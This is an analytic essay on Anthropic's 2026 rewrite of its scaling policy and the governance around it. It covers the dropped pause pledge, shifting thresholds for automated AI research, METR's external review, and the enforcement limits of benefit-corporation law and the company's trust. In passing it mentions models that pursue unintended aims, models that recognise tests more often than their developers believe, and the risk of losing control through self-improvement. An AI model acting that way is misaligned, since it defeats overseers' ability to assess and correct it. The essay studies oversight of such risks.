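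Williams and Freund note that the old policy described safeguards for two levels beyond current models, while Version 3.0 describes them for only one. The new policy also no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and Anthropic did not explain why.

### When the new policy still requires a delay

Appendix A of the new policy contains what remains of the pause pledge. It requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model the company calls "highly capable". In February, that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

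Anthropic must delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but the duty ends sooner if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Suppose it needs twelve months to make its model safe and its nearest competitor is nine months behind. It would have to wait at first, but after perhaps six months it could decide that its lead was no longer significant and continue with the safeguards unfinished.

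Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can show that its models are safe. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' protections before continuing. This duty does not apply if even one competitor near the frontier is careless.

In the remaining case, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

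These rules don't cover some dangerous models. A model might be able to help design a new pathogen but not to speed up AI research much. Appendix A would not require Anthropic to delay that model, even if its competitors were years behind.

The table below compares the policies for a highly capable model whose safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Pause | Delay until the model is safe or the lead is gone |
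| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| One close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses its exception | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing | Pause | No duty to delay |

Anthropic has therefore reversed its default. It used to start from strict requirements, which it might loosen if a competitor was dangerously lax. Now it starts from looser requirements and tightens them if its competitors are strict or far behind. The reversal matters most when the evidence is thin, because Anthropic can now continue development in cases where it would previously have had to keep its safeguards in force.

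Karnofsky defends this choice, arguing that if Anthropic had to pause whenever it lacked proof about its competitors, it might have to make a very damaging halt that nobody thought would help. He expects the appendix to do little good or harm, and sees it mainly as a statement of intent.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

When it announced the change, Anthropic said its thresholds had turned out to be much blurrier than it expected. On biological weapons, the company was still in the gray zone Karnofsky describes, and long laboratory studies could not resolve this quickly enough, because more powerful models are already available by the time the studies end.

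A central hope behind the policy was that Anthropic could use each crossed threshold as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but this uncertainty left it with only a weak case. Anthropic also found that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and that AI safety discussions had made little progress at the US federal level. It still expected to need government help with the highest safeguards, some of which it thought it might be unable to build alone.

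Anthropic cited, as an example, RAND's judgment that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". That judgment only partly supports the change, because the standard Anthropic turned into a recommendation was mainly the less demanding Level 4. Karnofsky's worry about having to pause for years applies to both levels, because it concerned state-backed thieves in general.

Anthropic could have formally kept the pledge by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for that, since outsiders would have found such a change harder to notice than an open withdrawal.

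Karnofsky instead says that he mainly wanted the rewrite to correct design flaws. The most serious was the pressure he had felt not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. He expects more honest assessments if a finding of high risk no longer triggers a pause. He began arguing for the rewrite in February 2025, and he says that the poor prospects for regulation had been clear well before it appeared. He also did not think that the models of early 2026 posed a high risk of catastrophe.

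That is probably right, but any rule with serious consequences creates the same pressure. Anthropic could also have relieved that pressure while keeping the pause pledge, by letting someone outside the company make the finding.

The goals were also too remote to guide anyone's work. Karnofsky saw staff work urgently toward ASL-3, which they could reach. For ASL-4, they could either gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the threshold was still far away. He compares this to a runner who trains for a world record and does worse than one trying to beat a personal best.

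Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the exception. Karnofsky opposed this because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. He also doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone, and feared that other companies would learn only that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within about two years, so he did not want to wait.

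Williams and Freund agree that dropping the pledge openly was better than keeping it and then claiming the exception. But they think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before it released models above a certain level. Anthropic could also have kept a pledge to pause for a short, fixed period, since most of its reasons for withdrawing concern a halt that might last for years.

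The change loosened a duty and directly benefited the company, and both are grounds for suspicion. But Anthropic announced it prominently and before a pause was due. One lesser duty may have been close to taking effect. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was becoming hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims, and the change turned that requirement into a recommendation. Anthropic probably gained little from this, because it had just voluntarily published a report on much the same risk.

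### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The strongest evidence that Anthropic made a promise is what its employees said about the policy. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. He says some also told him they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it.

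Those conversations were private, but some of the evidence is public. In 2023, Hubinger pointed a critic to the policy's second page, called the conditions for pausing "very clear", and said the critic could not have read the document. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 its probability was about zero.

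Hubinger denies that his comments misled anyone. He says he was describing where the policy's lines were, and never said that Anthropic would not move them. He also says the case for such policies always depended on governments turning them into law, which he now considers extremely unlikely. He did present regulation as the next step in 2023, which supports his account of the original case. But a company can hope its promise will become law without making the promise conditional on that.

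Karnofsky bases his defense on the revision clause and the exception for competitors. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if competitors did not, and that the company is responsible for that impression. But he says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans based on those promises. Habryka gives a fairly specific account of what employees said, but he does not name the employees in the private conversations.

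The exception doesn't justify what Anthropic did, because Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The exception also allowed Anthropic to lower particular safeguards in response to a particular danger, whereas version 3.0 removed the general duty in advance. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic had presented the exception as an emergency measure, and that if it meant to hold back only when others did too, it should have said so.

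The remaining defense is the revision clause, which does cover the rewrite because it doesn't limit what the board may change. But if the clause is a complete defense, then "commit" meant only that Anthropic would follow the policy until it adopted a different one. A careful reader could have concluded this in 2023. Yet employees argued with people who doubted the pledge, and the company benefited when others believed it. Habryka thinks this belief made it more acceptable to work at Anthropic and protected its staff from criticism.

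Habryka and Mowshowitz do not want Anthropic to restore the pledge. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change in advance. They argue that someone can be right to break a promise and still be held responsible for making it, and that others should trust the company's next promises less.

Anthropic seems to have broken a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, although it followed its written rules. It gave people good reason to expect a pause under certain conditions, let them rely on this, and then withdrew the pledge without their consent. Secretly training a model past the threshold, or changing the policy on the day of an alarming test, would have been much worse. Anthropic's main fault came earlier, when it didn't correct people who read its policy as a stronger commitment than it was prepared to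 honor.

Williams and Freund are less critical. They disliked the rewrite at first, mostly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably, partly because they had never expected the company to pause and partly because they valued the new reports and goals. They think Anthropic can rebuild trust only by following through on the new policy.

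### How Anthropic has carried out the new policy

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the part of the policy meant to push staff to improve safeguards. Anthropic may change the roadmap's goals, but it has promised to try not to lower them merely because it cannot reach them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching its ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is a modest achievement, but Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

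A harder goal was to build an internal method for getting around the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons that found at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The company compared its automated system with reward programs that had run from April to September. It was only moderately confident of success when it set the goal in February, so this one does look ambitious as well as achievable, although Anthropic both set the test and judged the result.

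The October version of the Roadmap adds a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must discuss the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it decides to proceed partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If competitors' risks are a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic could therefore proceed with a model whose risks it considered high, but it would have to say so publicly.

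Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, analyzes misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, over more than sixty pages. Some critics had worried that companies could satisfy the reporting requirement with a few empty pages. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Karnofsky explains that suitable reviewers are hard to find because Anthropic's employees have many friends in the small field of AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work.

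Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1, of April 2, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Anthropic accurately described this as a clarification, since any company is already free to pause its own work. The new sentence gives employees reason to expect that Anthropic would consider a proposal to pause, but it does not require the company to pause.

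Anthropic used that freedom in November, when it delayed a training run although no published pledge clearly required it to. That month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Since February, Anthropic's own policy has relied mostly on the company's willingness. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about the company if it ever made a long pause at real cost to itself.

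Version 3.2, in late April, gave the trust more say over outside reviews. A month later, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new definition, the model must be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist throughout the work, but the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19. It is hard to say whether this loosened the policy, because a model that makes experts somewhat faster might have crossed only the old threshold, while one that could replace the expert in making a weapon as deadly as COVID-19, but no deadlier, would cross only the new one.

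Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, appears to be the latest version. Until then, all staff with regular security clearance were entitled to see the full Risk Reports. Now Anthropic must show them to at least 200 employees and can give the rest a version with a few parts removed. It explained that the company was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive, which is a reasonable security concern. Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version of a report is misleading. Two hundred is still a lot of people who could do so, but Anthropic did not say how it would choose them. A group made up mostly of senior managers would be a weaker check than one that included many of the researchers who test the models.

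The same amendment allows Anthropic to divide a report among several outside reviewers, so no single reviewer has to see all of it. But Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version and try to give a brief reason for each.

### Did other companies follow?

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. Karnofsky hoped that others would adopt similar policies. He thinks no frontier company would pause for long because of such a document, and would rather companies admitted this. The two views overlap, because Williams and Freund also want other companies to publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps.

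Little evidence so far suggests that Anthropic's decision caused other developers to weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added allowances for competitors' actions to their policies in early 2025, a year before Anthropic rewrote its own. Since that rewrite, Google DeepMind has raised the level of security it recommends, and OpenAI announced no loosening of its rules when it stopped some of its training in August.

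## Who decides that a danger threshold has been reached?

A company can avoid a commitment without amending its policy by deciding that the commitment does not apply yet. Most safety frameworks leave that decision to the company, which chooses the tests, interprets the scores and announces whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The commitment weakens if the company keeps resolving its doubts in favor of continuing.

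### From a test score to a verdict

Test scores leave a lot of room for judgment about whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Testing this directly would require asking such people to build weapons, so developers use substitutes, such as quizzes about laboratory problems or trials in which volunteers do harmless parts of the work with and without the model.

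Two careful teams could agree on a model's test score and still disagree about whether it has reached a danger threshold. Suppose a model gets 70 percent on a test where trained biologists average 60. Staff first have to decide whether they have tested it thoroughly enough, since the same model might score 85 with better prompts and tools. They also have to judge whether a novice advised by the model would succeed in a real laboratory, where much depends on hands-on skill, and how much extra success counts as "significant".

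Anthropic's own specialists make the assessment and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. Employees can anonymously report suspected violations, such as a skipped test, but this helps less if the two executives interpret ambiguous evidence leniently, because the policy leaves that judgment to them.

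### Anthropic's finding against its own model

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution while it continued to study the model. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model could help novices make weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not shown that the model could provide such help. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required staff to argue from the evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold, so uncertainty counted in favor of safeguards.

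A company can therefore reach a finding about its own model that hurts its business somewhat, since the filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from customers. But Anthropic had the safeguards ready on the day of release, so the finding did not keep the model off the market. Anthropic had also loosened the matching security standard eight days earlier. A finding that stopped training would have been a much harder test of the company's judgment.

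A company can declare that a duty applies and still fail to carry it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025, when the safeguards began, until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and disclosed it in its risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be skeptical of such reports at first, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to. That seems fair, but outsiders had believed for eleven months that the filters were fully in place, and they learned otherwise only because the company told them.

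### The changing definition of automated research

Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for models that can automate AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 and has redefined it several times. The company worries about this ability because faster research could bring every other danger sooner, perhaps before anyone has built the safeguards.

| In force from | What crosses the threshold |
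|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: fully automating entry-level AI research. Higher level: dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year |
| April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
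| July 2026 | The same replacement test, or a pace that is double both the expected one and the fastest extended pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, so doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the change.

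The April version made the threshold harder for outsiders to check. The earlier baseline, progress from 2018 to 2024, is on record, even if people measure it differently. The new baseline is how fast Anthropic would be moving today without AI, which nobody can observe because its researchers use AI all the time. The new comparison is closer to what Anthropic cares about, but the company has to estimate the baseline.

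In July, Anthropic added a second comparison, with the fastest pace it had actually sustained over at least three generations of models. This is easier to check and harder to exceed. Suppose a company's best pace before AI helped was 10 points a year on some index of ability. Its actual pace is now 13, but it thinks progress would have slowed to 6 without AI because researchers have used up the easy ideas. Under the April definition, the company has crossed the threshold if automation is a substantial cause, since 13 is more than twice 6, but the July definition would require a pace of 20.

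Anthropic explained that if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, there may be good reason to expect steady progress rather than further acceleration. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the work of building better ones. For the same reason, the threshold now requires that a continuing trend seem likely to bring even faster progress, whereas in April it required only that the trend could do so. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

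The reasoning is sound, but the timing is awkward because the higher threshold took effect on July 8 and Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models as of July 15. Crossing the threshold would have made an outside review compulsory if the public version of the report left out important evidence, but it would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic invited a review anyway, so it probably gained little from the change.

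### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic had already struggled to support its verdicts on automated research. In February 2026 it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because few people had answered it and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

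By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer helped much, because its models had reached the top of the scale. It still rated the risk low. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version of the report, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

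In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Anthropic showed METR training data, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models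 itself.

METR's November review had better terms than a lighter review a few weeks earlier. The earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether the missing material mattered.

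In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. The reason for the removals is serious, since a cautious company should not publish ways to speed up AI research. But McCandlish is one of the two people who make the final determination, so the public has to trust either those two people or an evaluator whose best evidence it cannot see.

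### How far apart honest estimates can be

METR's published figures would support more than one verdict. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Its main measurement, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. With the threshold at 2, an executive could use a defensible method to conclude either that it had been reached or that it had not.

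The cause of the speedup is even less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Reports from researchers about their own work cannot settle the matter either. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could fit with a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which AI has not sped up, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. Discovering algorithms takes both researchers' labor, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery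 is proportional to

√(*L* × *C*).

With *C* fixed, discoveries come *k* times as fast only if labor increases by *k*². Speeding them up two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much labor, and Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier discoveries run out sooner. By the same formula, researchers who actually work twice as fast would speed up discovery only about 1.4 times. A company would declare the threshold crossed much too early if it took its staff's sense of speed at face value, though it might miss a real change if it dismissed that evidence entirely.

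Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. She applied Anthropic's definition to METR's public findings and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. Her conclusion differed from the one Anthropic had published in August.

### A threshold met by expectation

Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic changed its own assessment and said it had determined that it met the threshold. It did so in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, where it had to describe its risks to investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the filing with its earlier versions. In the previous one, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new one, it also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any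 current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the definition lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Waiting for proof would be risky because benchmark scores are available only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

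An expectation is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. As of November 12, Zinner could find no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that wanted its threshold to alert the public would surely have announced the crossing somewhere more prominent than the risk section of a prospectus.

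### What the finding required

The determination did not trigger a general duty to pause, because Anthropic had removed that duty in February. For a model that crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans systematic checks for misaligned behavior and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider, in addition to its security projects and central logs. It had already begun some of this work.

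Anthropic's firmest duties depend on what it concludes about a particular model. Outside review is compulsory only for a report on a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, and it had just concluded that its newest released model had not. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, but a forecast about future models would not necessarily trigger this requirement.

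Appendix A, which contains the remaining duties to delay, does cover models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, so the finding may have satisfied the first condition for a delay. But those duties also depend on firm evidence about competitors, which is hard to get when several companies are close to the frontier. Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the finding's implications and that further reports would follow.

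### OpenAI and the meaning of one clause

In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI had already treated the model as its first to reach the high level for cyberattacks, so the dispute was about the wording of the safeguard requirement rather than the model's score. The complaint concerned protections against the model itself pursuing harmful aims, not OpenAI's measures against malicious users.

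OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those protections only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work toward a goal for a long time without supervision. It had no definitive test of such autonomy, but indirect tests suggested that the model lacked it. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law, including a California statute that requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

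OpenAI's interpretation makes some technical sense, because a model that soon loses track of its plans is less likely to carry out a dangerous one. But OpenAI resolved two uncertainties in its own favor, first about what its rule meant and then about an ability it could not properly measure. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, since that party could have written it more clearly. By that standard, OpenAI should have applied the safeguards or clarified the clause before the release.

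### Who should bear the doubt

The companies have a good defense for their difficulties. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Independent experts have not predicted them well either. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Anthropic had fixed a precise test in 2024, its models would probably be too capable for it to be useful now.

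The company may also have reasons to find that a threshold has been crossed. The temptation to reach a lenient verdict is strongest when a finding would stop work, which the November determination did not do. Karnofsky, who had felt pressure not to find a threshold crossed, expected more honest assessments once such a finding no longer forced a pause. The determination is some evidence for his view, although a company selling shares can also be liable for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus. Investors may even have welcomed the news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read AI-driven self-improvement as the core of the business plan that Anthropic had presented to them.

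Even when an ability is hard to measure, a developer still has to choose what to do while the answer is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic had to show that its model was far enough from a threshold, could not do so, and applied its safeguards. Under the current policy, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. METR's finding that a crossing was plausible would probably have triggered a duty under the older rule, but it did not trigger one under the newer rule.

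If the company bears the burden of doubt, it will sometimes restrict a harmless model. That seems acceptable when the restriction is a filter, extra monitoring or an outside review. Mistakenly imposing a halt that might last years is much more serious, so Karnofsky's reluctance to act on unclear evidence is easier to accept in that case. Anthropic removed both the general duty to halt and the older rule about doubt in the same rewrite, but its objections to a long halt did not require it to drop the rule for lighter measures.

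## What can benefit-corporation status and Anthropic's trust enforce?

Anthropic's executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its board can rewrite the policy that sets the consequences. On paper, both have less freedom than executives and directors at an ordinary company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Most of those directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Both arrangements are written into Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its main governing document, so they are harder to change than a safety policy. But they can hold the company to a promise to stop development only if somebody has both the right and the motive to use them.

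### What the directors of a benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a form the state created in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, states that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

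The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Suppose a board must decide whether to delay a training run for six months, which would cost shareholders $4 billion and somewhat reduce the chance of a serious accident. Directors are deemed to have done their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A board that weighs these considerations passes this test whether it delays the run or goes ahead.

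The PBC form mainly protects directors who want to give up profit. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best value for shareholders when it sells control of the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have considered other interests.

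No court had ruled on the duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case. A private PBC needed money, and a committee of its independent directors negotiated financing with two existing investors, one of which had two designees on the board. The investors received debt that they could convert into shares, which would raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued, mainly arguing that the committee had not properly checked whether the market offered better terms.

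The court dismissed the claims. It held that PBC directors who sell control cannot seek only the best price, because they must balance all three interests. The shareholders had complained only about their own finances and had not challenged the balancing as a whole. The court also read the phrase about sound judgment very narrowly, so that an informed and disinterested decision fails only if it amounts to waste, roughly giving away the company's assets.

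Simmerman and her colleagues conclude that a PBC board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its stock offering, and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, but their reading follows closely from the statute. Another law firm, Cooley, advises boards in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) to thoroughly document how they balanced the interests. Such a record would protect a board equally well whether it chose speed or caution.

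Anthropic's directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but they have almost no obligation to do so. This helps somewhat if the board wants to pause, because it need not fear losing a shareholder lawsuit over the decision. But a pause pledge is meant to constrain a board that would rather not pause, and the law also protects a board that decides to continue.

### Who can sue, and how a company can leave

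Anthropic's stated benefit is for humanity, but the public cannot sue to enforce it. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. This rule is practical, because if everyone with an interest in AI could sue Anthropic's directors, somebody would do so over almost every decision. But it leaves enforcement entirely to shareholders, who may have the most to gain from continuing development.

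Shareholders of a private PBC can sue over the balancing duty only if they hold, individually or together, at least 2 percent of its shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. At the offer price of $83, a 2 percent stake would be worth about $28 billion, while $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares. Many more investors therefore became able to sue when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

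Even a shareholder who wins may recover little in damages. Delaware companies usually exempt their directors from damages for anything less serious than bad faith or disloyalty. If directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance competing interests counts as neither, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Owning stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict, so a director with $50 million in company shares could vote against a costly pause and still count as disinterested.

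Shareholders also get fairly little information to support a lawsuit. A PBC must send them a statement at least every two years that gives its public-benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and an assessment of its success. The board sets the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it. A company that wanted to bind itself more tightly could adopt those requirements and also state in its certificate that failing to balance the interests counts as disloyalty, which would put its directors' own money at risk.

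A company can also give up PBC status. An older version of the statute required a two-thirds vote for certain amendments and mergers, a rule covered in an appendix to a legal guide hosted by AALS (2021), an association of American law schools. The current statute has no such rule, so the ordinary procedure applies. The board proposes an amendment to the certificate, which passes with a majority of the votes unless the certificate requires more. Anthropic's co-founders now hold slightly more than half of the general vote, but the board has to propose the amendment first, so directors chosen by the trust could probably block it.

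### How the trust works

Anthropic added the trust because PBC status only lets directors protect the mission, and somebody still has to choose directors who will. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It is a purpose trust, meaning that it serves an aim instead of the particular beneficiaries most trusts have. Its aim is the same balance of profit and public benefit that the company's directors must pursue.

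The trust has five seats. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they must consult the company before making appointments. The prospectus describes them as financially disinterested, so they should be less tempted than shareholders to let a profitable project continue. They may request any information reasonably appropriate to their task, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

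The trust's main power comes from its Class T shares, which pay it nothing but let it elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how this power grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money. In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors and was due to elect three eventually. The board later grew to seven seats, and in February 2026 the trust gained the right to fill four of them, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge the same month.

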